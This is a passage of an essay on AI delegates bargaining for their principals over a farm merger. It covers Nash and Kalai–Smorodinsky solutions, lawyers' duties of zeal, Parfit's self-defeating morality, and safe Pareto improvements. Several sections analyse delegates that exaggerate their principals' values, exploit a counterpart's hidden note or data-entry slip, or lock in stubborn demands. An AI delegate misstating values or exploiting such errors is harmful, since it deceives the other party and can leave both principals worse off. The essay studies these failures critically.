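On the curved frontier, every division corresponds to a different pair of weights, so delegates can settle the division by agreeing on the weights. This fails when the frontier is straight. Suppose the joint agent can move utility between Ana and Ben one for one, so that *a* + *b* is always 140. All three solutions then pick (60, 80), where each party gains 40, but no choice of weights reliably produces that division. With equal weights, every division scores 70, so the joint agent has no reason to prefer (60, 80) to (100, 40). With a weight of 0.51 for Ana, the joint agent gives her all 140, or 100 if the contract keeps Ben at his disagreement point. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs had the same problem.

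The delegates could settle the division with money instead. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange a token for a cent, and Bob can exchange one for $10 million. If they can only divide tokens, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, both solutions give him all the tokens, worth $1 billion to him, and have him pay her $500 million. When each party values every additional dollar the same and has enough money to make the payments, the frontier becomes straight, and both solutions maximize the total and split the surplus equally.

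So payments divide the surplus rather than repair the weights, while the joint agent puts equal weights on money and runs the farms for the largest total. The post also mentions letting agents transfer weight to each other, but on a straight frontier a small transfer either leaves the division unchanged or moves it all the way to one end.

Some readers of the post doubted that an equal split would be fair. One thought it gave Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. The writer replied that the rate was luck and that Alice's agreement was as necessary as Bob's, though if Bob had paid heavily to develop his ability, he should recover that cost first. Another reader thought a purely rational Alice should expect no more than $1, the most she could get from the tokens without payments. The writer then asked whether anyone would program a computer acting for them to accept $1 out of $1 billion.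 Few people would, but their reluctance shows only that they want the computer to bargain, not that half is the right amount.

Delegates without money to transfer could choose between outcomes at random. Nash allowed that a fair bargain might use chance to decide who gains. On the straight frontier, a coin toss between (100, 40) and (20, 120) gives averages of 60 and 80. One of the two principals would end up no better off than with no merger, even though that principal's delegate could truthfully have reported an expected gain of 40 before the toss. The delegates could also design the joint agent to maximize the product of gains instead of a weighted sum. That picks (60, 80) without a coin toss, but the delegates would have to agree on the disagreement point and build it into the design.

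### What the Nash solution predicts

These methods can produce whatever division the delegates want, but they don't determine which division Ana's delegate should seek. Nash described his solution as the amount that each person "should expect to get". That phrase can express a prediction, as when a traveler should expect rain in Scotland, or an entitlement, as when a worker should expect to be paid.

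Binmore (1988), in *Gauthier and Nash*, accepts only the first. He takes the Nash solution to predict what people will agree on if each pursues their own interest under certain ideal conditions. He treats the result like a sum in arithmetic, so whether anyone likes it is irrelevant.

The best support for this reading comes from models of haggling. Nash himself later derived a solution from a model of the negotiation as well as from general conditions. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied a more natural procedure, in which the two sides take turns to make offers for as long as they like. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain why it has a definite result. Suppose that each round of delay makes a deal worth 10 percent less to both sides, and let *x* be the fraction of the surplus that the side making an offer can keep. The other side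 could refuse, make the next offer and keep *x* itself, but by then *x* would be worth only 0.9*x*. It will therefore accept 0.9*x* today. The two fractions add up to one, so

*x* + 0.9*x* = 1,

and *x* is about 0.53. If a round costs only 1 percent, *x* is about 0.503. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the sides split the surplus equally, as the Nash solution would. On a curved frontier, equally patient sides also approach the Nash solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, reached the same limit with a model in which the parties fear that the talks will break down rather than that they will drag on.

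Other models give similar results for different reasons. In Rasmusen's model, being tough raises the risk that talks break down. Whoever stands to get the larger share would lose more if they did, and so has less reason to be tough. This pushes the parties toward an even split.

The prediction changes if one side is less patient. When waiting costs Ana three times as much as it costs Ben, she gets only a quarter of the surplus on a straight frontier. On the curved one, the parties end up where

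(*a* − 20)^(1/*r*) × (*b* − 40)^(1/*s*)

is largest, where *r* and *s* are the rates at which Ana and Ben lose value by waiting. (This assumes that both farms earn their no-deal payoffs while the talks go on.) That point is (28, 96) only if

*r*/*s* = (56 × 96) / (8 × 28) = 24.

So equally capable delegates could arrive at (28, 96) if Ana were 24 times as impatient as Ben. She might be, if a bank were about to take her farm. But AI delegates can exchange offers in seconds, so delay probably matters much less than the risk that the talks collapse for some outside reason. Binmore and colleagues found in their 1989 survey that when this risk dominates, the two sides' bargaining power becomes nearly equal.

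This prediction can help Ana show that her delegate was not diligent, as the price of a neighbor's house helped Knatchbull. If competent delegates in the same position would usually get her around 64, a result of 28 needs an explanation. Her extreme impatience would explain it, and her delegate's ignorance might too. The models assume that each side knows what the other wants, but Ana's delegate had no way of knowing that Ben would accept anything above 40.

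It does not create a right to 64, however. The sides in Rubinstein's model reach the Nash solution because each tries to get more and the other stops it. If Ben's delegate carelessly let Ana's get more than 64, the prediction would be wrong, but the theory would not require Ana's delegate to give back the difference. According to the 1989 survey, the theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement is.

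The prediction also depends on the procedure. A game designed by the economist Hervé Moulin leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. The parties first bid probabilities, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other party accepts, a referee holds a lottery that carries out the deal with the winning probability and otherwise leaves both at the disagreement point. If the other party refuses, it may make one counterproposal on the same terms. Binmore finds these rules unnatural and asks where the referee came from and why anyone would obey. That is a fair question about people haggling in a market, but a company that hosts AI delegates could supply a referee and enforce whatever rules it chose. Ana's delegate might then owe her some care in choosing where to negotiate as well as what to say.

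### The solutions as standards of fairness

If "should expect" instead means "is entitled to", Ana is owed the share that a bargaining solution assigns her, and her delegate breaches its duty if it settles for less. Nash's paper gives this reading some support, since it describes the solution as representing the deals the parties might accept as "fair bargains". From the 1950s, others treated the solution as a guide for arbitrators.

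Binmore objects that fairness requires comparing what different people gain, which Nash's conditions forbid. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money and barter their belongings. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. These numbers can't show whether the trade is fair to Jack, because they are on unrelated scales. By this argument, the egalitarian solution has a better claim to be a standard of fairness, if someone can say what one unit is worth to each party. Two delegates that each report their own principal's utility, and gain by misreporting it, are badly placed to do that.

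The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to derive fairness from rational bargaining without such comparisons. Each party first claims the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than without cooperation. Ana would claim 91.7 and Ben 98.0. Both must then concede something, and Gauthier measures each concession as a fraction of the gain the party first claimed. The parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Gauthier argued that nobody has reason to make a bigger relative concession than the others need to make, and that everyone knows the others are in the same position. He concluded that justice requires the same outcome that rational bargainers would accept.

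For two parties, this rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. At (64.7, 76.2), Ana and Ben each concede about 38 percent of their claims. At (28, 96), Ana concedes 89 percent and Ben 3 percent, and that gap is a fairly good measure of her grievance. Gauthier also does not let parties improve their starting positions by harming each other, so Ben's threat to divert the stream does not improve his.

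The weak point in Gauthier's argument is the step from rationality to this particular rule. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, observes that Gauthier's theory is only a partial theory of justice, because it covers only the gains from cooperation, and that it depends on whether the rule of relative concession is workable and compelling. Binmore denies that any rule of rational bargaining holds regardless of the procedure, and thinks Gauthier added principles of his own. Binmore seems right, because a party in Rubinstein's model who can get more by waiting has a reason to wait, whatever the size of the other party's relative concession.

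We can't rely on custom to pick one rule for all cases either. Tatur, in *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, asks which division a society could most easily maintain as a norm when people can depart from norms at a cost. The answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology. *Gains from trade*, a forum post on deals between powerful AIs, finds neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution quite right, and objects that the second sacrifices expected results for fairness.

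Ana's delegate could still have a duty to follow a particular bargaining solution if she told it to, or if she and Ben had agreed on one before the talks. Two delegates that favor different solutions might fail to reach a deal, which is a reason to agree on one early. But in both cases the delegate's duty comes from the instruction or the agreement. Without either, a duty to get Ana a fair share needs a moral argument that she was entitled to that share, and Gauthier's is the most developed.

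Such a duty also sets a maximum as well as a minimum, which is odd for a duty of loyalty. If Ana's fair share is 64.7, then Ben's is 76.2, and her delegate would do wrong by taking more for her. Ana has an interest in the minimum but not in the maximum, which protects Ben. He may deserve that protection, but it can't be part of what her delegate owes her.

### If Ben would give up 90

The largest-share duty and the fair-share duty conflict when the other side is willing to concede more than a fair share. Suppose Ben's delegate would accept (90, 43.6), which still leaves Ben 3.6 units better off than with no merger. Ana's delegate must take the 90 under a largest-share duty, but must stop well below 90 under a fair-share duty based on any of the three solutions.

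Lawyers face the same choice. In *Mere-Zeal, Hyper-Zeal and the Ethical Obligations of Lawyers*, the philosopher Tim Dare (2004) distinguishes mere zeal, which means working hard to get clients what the law entitles them to, from hyper-zeal, which means pursuing every advantage the law can be made to yield. In *The Counsel of Rogues?*, Dare (2009) argues that the lawyer's role, properly understood, justifies something more limited than the hyper-zeal that critics of the profession often assume it demands.

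The rules for American lawyers tend toward the same view, at least on paper. Luban (2020), in *Fiduciary Legal Ethics, Zeal, and Moral Activism*, quotes an official comment on the diligence rule that says lawyers need not pursue everything they could possibly win for a client. But Luban notes that no rule punishes lawyers for hyper-zeal if they act lawfully. Luban thinks anyone who takes a strict view of lawyers as fiduciaries should reject the comment. On that view, an agent must press every advantage unless the client permits it to hold back, and an agent with moral qualms must either set them aside or resign.

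Dare's distinction seems to imply that Ana's delegate should secure what she is entitled to and leave the rest. A lawyer can look up a client's entitlements, but the law entitles Ana only to the farm she started with and whatever Ben has promised her. It doesn't settle who owns a surplus that a merger has yet to create. Someone who accepts Gauthier's argument can use 64.7 as Ana's entitlement, which makes mere zeal a fair-share duty. Someone who rejects it can be sure only that Ana was entitled to her delegate's honest and competent effort. Mere zeal then becomes a duty of diligence, which sets no figure at which the delegate must stop.

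Much depends on why Ben would give up 90. He may be doing it knowingly, perhaps because he is fond of Ana, or because he wants to retire and cares mainly that somebody looks after the land. Ben can waive his own fair share, and in that case he would have done so. If a delegate then refused the offer, Ana would lose about 26 units for the sake of a rule that neither principal had asked it to follow. The delegate would resemble the shopping agent that paid more to support a seller's stand on animal cruelty.

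Luban discusses two cases in which the other side has made no such choice. In the first, a lawyer receives a document from an opponent who forgot to remove hidden comments. Luban served on a Washington, D.C., bar committee that had to decide whether the lawyer may read them. Most members thought reading them was like searching an opponent's briefcase while he was out of the room, and the committee voted unanimously that it was dishonest. Luban voted with them for moral reasons, but thought that a strict duty to the client pointed the other way. If Ben's delegate sent a draft with a hidden note that Ben would accept anything above 40, a largest-share duty would require Ana's delegate to read and use it.

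In the second case, a lawyer in a corporate deal received a draft contract that did not resemble what the parties had agreed. The mistake greatly favored the lawyer's client, who would certainly have wanted to keep quiet about it. When the lawyer presents the problem to other lawyers in classes, they disagree about what to do. An American Bar Association opinion allows a lawyer to point out such a mistake without consulting the client, but it does not settle what to do if the client wants to exploit it.

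The same slip could easily happen in a merger. Suppose the delegates agree on weights of 0.45 for Ana and 0.55 for Ben, which would give Ana about 63.3 and Ben about 77.4, but Ben's delegate enters the weights in the wrong order. The joint agent will then give Ana about 77.4 and Ben about 63.3. A largest-share duty requires Ana's delegate to say nothing. Luban would have the delegate raise the matter with Ana first, since telling a client about a moral problem does not impose the agent's morality on the client, while hiding the problem makes the decision for the client.

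A fair-share duty does not fully explain what is wrong with keeping quiet, even though 77.4 is more than any of the three solutions would give Ana. Suppose the delegates had agreed on terms worth 28 to her, and a slip in the draft raised that to 40. Exploiting the slip would be just as dishonest, although she would still have less than her fair share under all three solutions.

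## What happens when every delegate must fight for its principal

If Ana's delegate has to fight for her share, Ben's delegate has to fight for his. The talks may then collapse, leaving Ana with 20 and Ben with 40, so a duty that sounds right for one delegate alone may harm the principals when every delegate follows it. This is the most serious objection to the share view. If it succeeds, Ana would be better off if all delegates owed their principals less.

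### Which duties both delegates can fulfil

If each delegate must get the largest possible share for its principal, their duties conflict, because no merger gives both Ana and Ben the most they could get. One could soften the duty so that each delegate must get the most that the other will in fact concede, however stubborn the other is. Both delegates can then comply, but almost any merger on the frontier would satisfy the duty. Suppose Ana's delegate will never accept less than 28 for her, and Ben's will never accept less than 96 for him. Then 28 is the most Ana's delegate can get and 96 is the most Ben's can get, so both comply. The softened duty therefore permits the merger Ana complains about, and it favors the more stubborn delegate.

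Diligence duties do not conflict, because each concerns a delegate's own work, and fair-share duties conflict only if the delegates follow different rules.

Even if both delegates can fulfil a duty, their principals may not be better off when they do.

### Parfit's parents

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that ordinary morality can defeat itself in this way. Most of us think we owe more to some people than to others, and Parfit's examples include our children, our clients and the people we represent. He imagined two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either give their own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a larger one.

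Suppose the smaller benefit is worth 10 and the larger one 20. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who puts their own child first makes that child better off by 10. But if both parents do this, each child gets 10, and if neither does, each gets 20. By doing what they morally ought to do for their own children, both parents leave those children worse off. Parfit called a moral theory with this defect "directly collectively self-defeating". He proposed that in such cases parents should all do what is better for all the children, at least when enough of the others will do the same, but he did not conclude that they should care less about their own.

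Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study the same problem for AI agents. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. By taking turns on the motorway they could average 4. The same paper proves that the loss can be far larger. Even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and plays perfectly, the only equilibrium can cost the principals nearly the whole difference between their best and worst possible results. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own.)

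Not every failed negotiation has this structure. If Ben's delegate will not move from (28, 96) and Ana's delegate holds out until the talks collapse, Ana gets 20 when she could have had 28, so her delegate has not done its best for her. Someone who holds the share view can accept this and say that the delegate's duty never required it to hold out.

### Hidden values

Suppose Ana has a tractor to sell and Ben may want it. Each of them could value the tractor at anything from $0 to $1,000, with every value equally likely, and each delegate knows only its own principal's value. Each delegate writes down a price. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ana's, he buys the tractor at the average of the two.

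If both delegates write down the true values, Ben buys the tractor whenever it is worth more to him than to Ana. Together they gain about $167 on average, or $83 each. But Ana's delegate can do better for her by asking for more than the tractor is worth to her. She then gets half of the increase whenever the sale still goes through, and if the increase is small, she loses only sales that would have brought her very little.

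The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which Ana's delegate asks for two thirds of her value plus $250, and Ben's delegate offers two thirds of his value plus about $83. Ben therefore buys the tractor only if it is worth at least $250 more to him than to Ana. If it is worth $300 to her and $500 to him, her delegate asks for $450, his delegate offers about $417, and there is no sale, although both would have gained at $400.

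To find the total loss, measure values in thousands of dollars and let *d* be the amount by which Ben's value exceeds Ana's. A gap of size *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain with honest prices is

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

In the equilibrium, only gaps of at least 1/4 lead to a sale, and the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 27/32, or about 84 percent. The delegates miss 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but those sales would have produced the smallest gains.

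The table shows a principal's average gain, depending on what the two delegates do. An exaggerating delegate follows the equilibrium formula but never trades at a loss.

| | Other delegate is honest | Other delegate exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Own delegate is honest | $83 | $52 |
| Own delegate exaggerates | $107 | $70 |

Ana's and Ben's delegates each do better for their own principal by exaggerating, whatever the other does. When both exaggerate, each principal averages $70 instead of $83. Parfit's parents are in the same position.

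Better rules cannot fully solve the problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied sales between two people with independent private values for an item. Each person's value could lie anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlapped. They showed that no procedure leads to a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more, if neither person has to take part in a sale they expect to lose by and no outsider puts in money.

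In the tractor example, a procedure that always produces the worthwhile sales has to reward each side for not exaggerating. Those rewards must be large enough that each side gains $167 on average, for a total of $333 between them. But the sales only create $167, so an outsider would have to supply the other $167. Without a subsidy, no procedure does better on average than Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

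Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example that the theorem does not cover, in which the item is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, because nobody has a value close enough to the price to gain by exaggerating. Even when some gains are lost, according to *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026), the best procedure captures at least half of the possible gains, however the values are distributed.

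The hidden values in a merger include what each principal would get without it and how much each cares about the different things the joint agent could do. A duty of diligence does not remove the temptation to misstate them. Competent negotiators rarely reveal their principal's reservation value, so both delegates could do their work well and still leave both principals worse off than two honest delegates would. This is a drawback of the share view, even in its mildest form. Ana and Ben could apply Parfit's remedy by agreeing before the talks that both delegates will disclose their principals' values and let the other side check them. A diligent delegate would propose this if it could be sure the other side would comply.

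### Tough delegates

Talks can also collapse when both sides know everything about each other. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a negotiator who cannot make concessions may get more than one who can, because the other side has to accept the negotiator's terms or go without a deal. A party can limit its own ability to concede by sending an agent with instructions that the agent cannot change and the other side can see, or by sending an agent that has its own reasons to be stubborn. For example, an insurance company may refuse to settle a claim that the insured driver would happily settle, because other claimants are watching.

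Suppose Ana can send either a flexible delegate or a tough one that refuses any deal worth less than 80 to her. If Ben's delegate is flexible, it will accept a deal worth 60 to him, since that beats 40. Ben's tough delegate would refuse any deal worth less than 96 to him. The table lists Ana's utility first.

| | Ben's delegate is flexible | Ben's delegate is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate is flexible | (60, 80) | (28, 96) |
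| Ana's delegate is tough | (80, 60) | (20, 40) |

A principal gains by being the only one with a tough delegate, but if both have one, there is no merger. Unlike exaggeration, toughness is not always the better choice. If Ana knew that Ben's delegate would be tough, she would send a flexible one and take 28. Because each chooses without knowing the other's choice, both may send tough delegates. In the equilibrium where each chooses at random, Ana sends a tough delegate 4 times in 9 and Ben 5 times in 7, so the merger fails about 32 percent of the time. On average Ana gets about 37 and Ben about 71, less than the 60 and 80 they would get from two flexible delegates.

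The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes how advanced AIs could fall into the same trap. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60 percent of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. By then, their locked-in demands add up to 120 percent. They could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but each might keep its demand unconditional for fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

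Delegation can also prevent a collapse. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who hire agents to play a game for them under contracts everyone can see. It proves that the right contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome of the game the only equilibrium. Ana and Ben could therefore use such contracts to secure (60, 80), but they could equally well use them to secure (28, 96), so they would still have to agree on which contracts to sign.

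A principal, or the company that supplies the delegate, normally chooses this kind of toughness. A law imposing a largest-share duty on every delegate would make that choice for all principals and companies, and would push Ana and Ben toward the bottom right corner of the table.

### Two ideas of a fair share

Delegates that want nothing more than a fair share can fail as well. Suppose that Ana's delegate follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and demands 64.7 for her, while Ben's follows the egalitarian solution and demands 80 for him. Since

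64.7² + 80² ≈ 10,586,

the two demands lie outside the frontier, and no merger can meet both. With 64.7 for Ana, the most that Ben can have is about 76.2. The delegates disagree over less than 4 units for Ben, but if neither gives way, Ana loses at least 40 units and Ben at least 36.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. They worry that companies will train AI negotiators separately, each with its own standard of fairness, and deploy them without coordinating. In their simplest example, two players must both choose B or both choose S. B gives them 4 and 1, S gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if their choices differ. A respectable principle supports each of three outcomes. B gives the larger total, S is better for the player who gets less, and a coin toss between the two gives averages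 of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product.

One algorithm that Stastny and colleagues tested cooperates according to a given standard and punishes a partner that departs from it. This works well when both partners have the same standard, but otherwise each may treat the other's idea of fair play as cheating. They found that agents able to switch between several standards cooperated significantly more. But flexibility can weaken a delegate's bargaining position. If Ana's delegate will accept any of the three bargaining solutions and Ben's will accept only equal gains, they will settle at (60, 80). That is far better for Ana than a collapse, but it gives Ben a reason to keep his delegate inflexible.

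Under the sufficiency view, a delegate accepts any gain, so it never lets the talks collapse over how to split the surplus. But two such delegates could settle at (21, 41), where both principals gain but nearly all of the surplus is wasted. If only one delegate accepts any gain, the other can take almost all of the surplus. A duty that works well for everyone has to make delegates press for better terms, but not so hard that they fail to reach a deal.

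### Delegates that can inspect each other

AI delegates may have an advantage over human negotiators, because they might be able to read each other's code and records. That would do most to solve the problem of hidden values. If Ben's delegate could see what Ana's delegate knows about the tractor, exaggeration would be pointless. (Ana could still lie to her own delegate.)

Inspection helps less with commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting times. The first principal gets 3 from the first time and 1 from the second, and the second principal gets the reverse. The third time gives each principal 1, and both get nothing if the assistants choose different times. Each assistant is a program that can read the other before it chooses.

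A stubborn program always insists on its principal's favorite time. A careful one also insists, but gives way if it finds that the other program will insist regardless. If each principal expects the other to send the careful program, each does best by sending the stubborn one. Both may then send stubborn programs, and there is no meeting. This can happen even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because each principal has to choose a program before seeing what the other will send.

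Inspection also would not settle a disagreement about fairness. It could show Ana's delegate that Ben's sincerely believes the gains should be equal, which might make Ana's less suspicious, but it would not show which delegate is right.

### Refusing some unfair offers

Some writers on AI bargaining propose that a delegate should sometimes accept an unfair offer, but not often enough for the other side to profit from making it.

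Suppose Ana's delegate considers (60, 80) fair, and Ben's makes a final offer of (28, 96). The fair merger would give Ben a gain of 40, and the offer would give him 56. If Ana's delegate accepts with probability *p*, and the talks otherwise end, Ben's average gain is 56*p*. This is less than 40 as long as

*p* < 40/56 ≈ 0.714.

So the delegate accepts with probability just under 0.714. Ben then gets just under 80 on average, and he would have done at least as well by offering (60, 80).

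In the single case, the rule costs Ana something. If her delegate always accepted, she would get 28. Under the rule she gets, on average, about

20 + 0.714 × 8 ≈ 25.7,

so she loses about 2.3 units, while Ben loses about 16. Judged by this one decision, her delegate has served her badly, because once the final offer is on the table, accepting it is better for her than gambling.

The benefit comes earlier, if Ben's delegate knows about the rule when it decides what to offer. If a fraction *s* of the delegates she meets respond to the rule by making the fair offer, and the rest demand 96 anyway, the rule is better for her than always accepting when

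60*s* + 25.7 × (1 − *s*) > 28,

which holds when *s* is above one in fifteen. So the rule can be loyal as a policy even though it sometimes leads the delegate to turn down a gain. But this defense depends on the other side knowing the policy and being able to respond to it. A delegate that no one can inspect, and that will never meet Ben again, has much less excuse for gambling with Ana's 28.

The rule is also gentler than a flat refusal when two delegates sincerely disagree. Suppose Ana's delegate thinks (64.7, 76.2) is fair, and Ben's offers (60, 80). Ben would gain 40 instead of 36.2, so Ana's delegate accepts about 90 percent of the time. The delegates could avoid the remaining risk of no deal by settling at (60, 76.2), which gives each principal what the other side's delegate considers fair for them. This outcome is slightly inside the frontier, since Ben could get 3.8 more without Ana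 getting less. But neither delegate can gain by claiming a more selfish standard, because its own principal's result depends on the other delegate's standard.

The rule does not specify which standard a delegate should start from. If Ana's delegate thought that Ben deserved only 40, it would reject every offer that gave him a gain, and the rule's only effect for Ana would be to prevent a merger.

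### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to leave the disagreement in place and try to make a collapse less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can send the army to claim the desert or hold back. If only one sends its army, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1, and if both send armies, they go to war and each gets −3. Neither country can predict what the representatives will do.

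Each country could give its representative new instructions, on condition that the other country does the same. The representatives must not raise an army, and can claim the desert only by sending their leader. They must also treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. To the representatives, the new game has the same structure as the old one, so they should play it the same way. But when both claim the desert, each country now gets a harmless payoff of 1 instead of a war.

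Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as if the representatives had played under their original instructions. The countries can make this comparison without assigning any probabilities.

This is a more demanding comparison than the disagreement point. Suppose that if Ana's and Ben's delegates simply fight it out, they reach (60, 80) with probability 0.7 and otherwise fail to agree. On average, the fight gives Ana

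0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48,

and the same calculation gives Ben 68. The merger at (28, 96) passes the sufficiency test, but it is much worse for Ana than letting the delegates fight. A merger at (50, 86.6), which also lies on the frontier, gives both principals more than the fight does on average.

Even that merger is not a *safe* improvement, because seven times out of ten the fight would have given Ana 60. The two sides could also easily disagree about such averages. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each side expects the other to give way, no fixed deal will look like an improvement to both. For example, if Ana's delegate expects to win 80 for her and Ben's expects to win 96 for him, no deal on the frontier would match both expectations.

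A safe version would let the delegates bargain as before and replace only the breakdown. If they reach (60, 80), it stands. If they fail, the farms merge on fallback terms that both principals prefer to (20, 40). Even (28, 96), which would leave Ana worse off on average if it replaced the talks entirely, would work as a fallback. It would raise the averages from (48, 68) to (50.4, 84.8).

The arrangement works only if the delegates bargain as they would have without it. If Ben's delegate knows that a breakdown will bring him 96, it will prefer that to (60, 80). It must therefore treat the fallback as if it were still worth only 40 to him, just as the representatives had to treat a clash of leaders as a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a party may refuse to join if it suspects that a milder fallback will lead the others to demand more. The comparison also shares a weakness with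 the disagreement point, since a principal with a more aggressive delegate may expect more from a fight and can then insist on more from any improvement on it.

Money makes safe improvements easier to find. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, two players each lose 9 if neither backs down. By committing to act differently and pay each other, they can reduce that loss to 2 without making any other outcome worse for either of them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if the players can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the result, much like insurance, a safe improvement exists in nearly every game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, payments between the players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger.

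Researchers have not settled which improvement the parties should choose. Any point on the frontier that gives Ana more than 20 and Ben more than 40 could serve as the fallback, and Ana and Ben want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that a party can still benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. Ana could then end up with a fallback close to (20, 98), which would raise her average only slightly above 48.

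DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer in which each program lists the improvements it would accept after a breakdown. If the lists overlap, the programs carry out an outcome from the overlap. They prove that both sides do at least as well by listing enough outcomes to guarantee each side the least it would get in any efficient outcome, provided neither expects the other to punish it for offering this. In the meeting example, the principals would get the third time slot, worth 1 to each, instead of a clash worth nothing.

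For Ana and Ben the guarantee is weaker. If Ana's delegate conceded as much as it could without making her worse off, she would get 20, the same as in a breakdown. The guarantee would help only if a breakdown were worse than going back to separate farms, for example by leading to a lawsuit over the stream. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee cannot be improved in general, since players with sufficiently mistaken beliefs can still fail to get more than it provides.

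So the delegates would still have to bargain over the fallback, though with less at stake, because it matters only in the three cases out of ten where the main talks fail. Depending on their choice, Ana's average result could range from 48 to about 69.5, and Ben's from 68 to about 85.4. A delegate that cared only that its principal gained something would have no reason to prefer one end of its principal's range to the other.

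## How a lasting merger differs from a single sale

Keppel and Knatchbull each sold one property. Once the sale was over, a bad agent could do them no further harm, and they could hire a better one next time. Principals in a merger may not get that chance. The two delegates settle the weights once, and the joint agent then applies them to every decision, including ones nobody had foreseen. Ana's delegate has shut down by then, so no agent is left whose job is to argue for her alone.

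Suppose the figures for the two farms are yearly. If Ana's delegate signs a one-year contract at (28, 96), and a better delegate gets her (60, 80) in each of the next nine years, she loses 32 units through the first delegate's mistake. If the first delegate instead merges the farms for ten years at (28, 96), she loses 320.

Even a merger on good terms can later leave one principal worse off than no merger would have. The merger at (60, 80) gives Ana a weight of 0.43. Suppose a new crop suits Ben's land so well that, for any amount the joint agent produces for Ana, it can now produce four times as much for Ben as before. It could leave Ana at 60 and give Ben 320. But because it keeps the old weights and Ben's utility is now easier to produce, it chooses about 18 for Ana and 393 for Ben. Ana would have had 20 without a merger.

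### When the two sides disagree about the future

When the principals' beliefs differ, an efficient joint agent has to shift its weights, and Critch and Russell worked out by how much. The agent uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It also multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed. If Ana starts with weight *w*, the ratio of her weight to Ben's becomes

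*w* × *P*(Ana) : (1 − *w*) × *P*(Ben),

where *P*(Ana) and *P*(Ben) are the probabilities that the two sides gave to those observations.

Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow that policy. It cuts every cake in half if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds. Above that range it gives every cake to Alice, and below it to Bob.

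*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes shifts in the principals' influence over a merged agent as a way of settling bets between them. As long as the two principals could still make a bet that both would like, the agent's policy is not efficient. An efficient agent has in effect made all those bets for them from the start, and it gives the winner more influence over its later decisions.

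Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, which on the original frontier would give each of them about 70.7. Ana's delegate puts the chance that a bridge in the next valley will open on time at 0.9, and Ben's delegate puts it at 0.1. The bridge makes no difference to either farm. If it opens late, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) : (0.5 × 0.9) = 1 : 9,

and Ana's weight falls to 0.1. After three independent misses of this kind the ratio is 1 to 729, and she has almost no influence left. Ana's delegate would have put the chance of three misses at one in a thousand, while Ben's would have put it at about 73 percent.

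With a weight of 0.1, Ana gets about 11.0 and Ben about 99.4. If the bridge had opened on time, the figures would have been the other way round. So before anyone knew about the bridge, each side expected

0.9 × 99.4 + 0.1 × 11.0 ≈ 90.6,

which is far more than the 70.7 from fixed weights.

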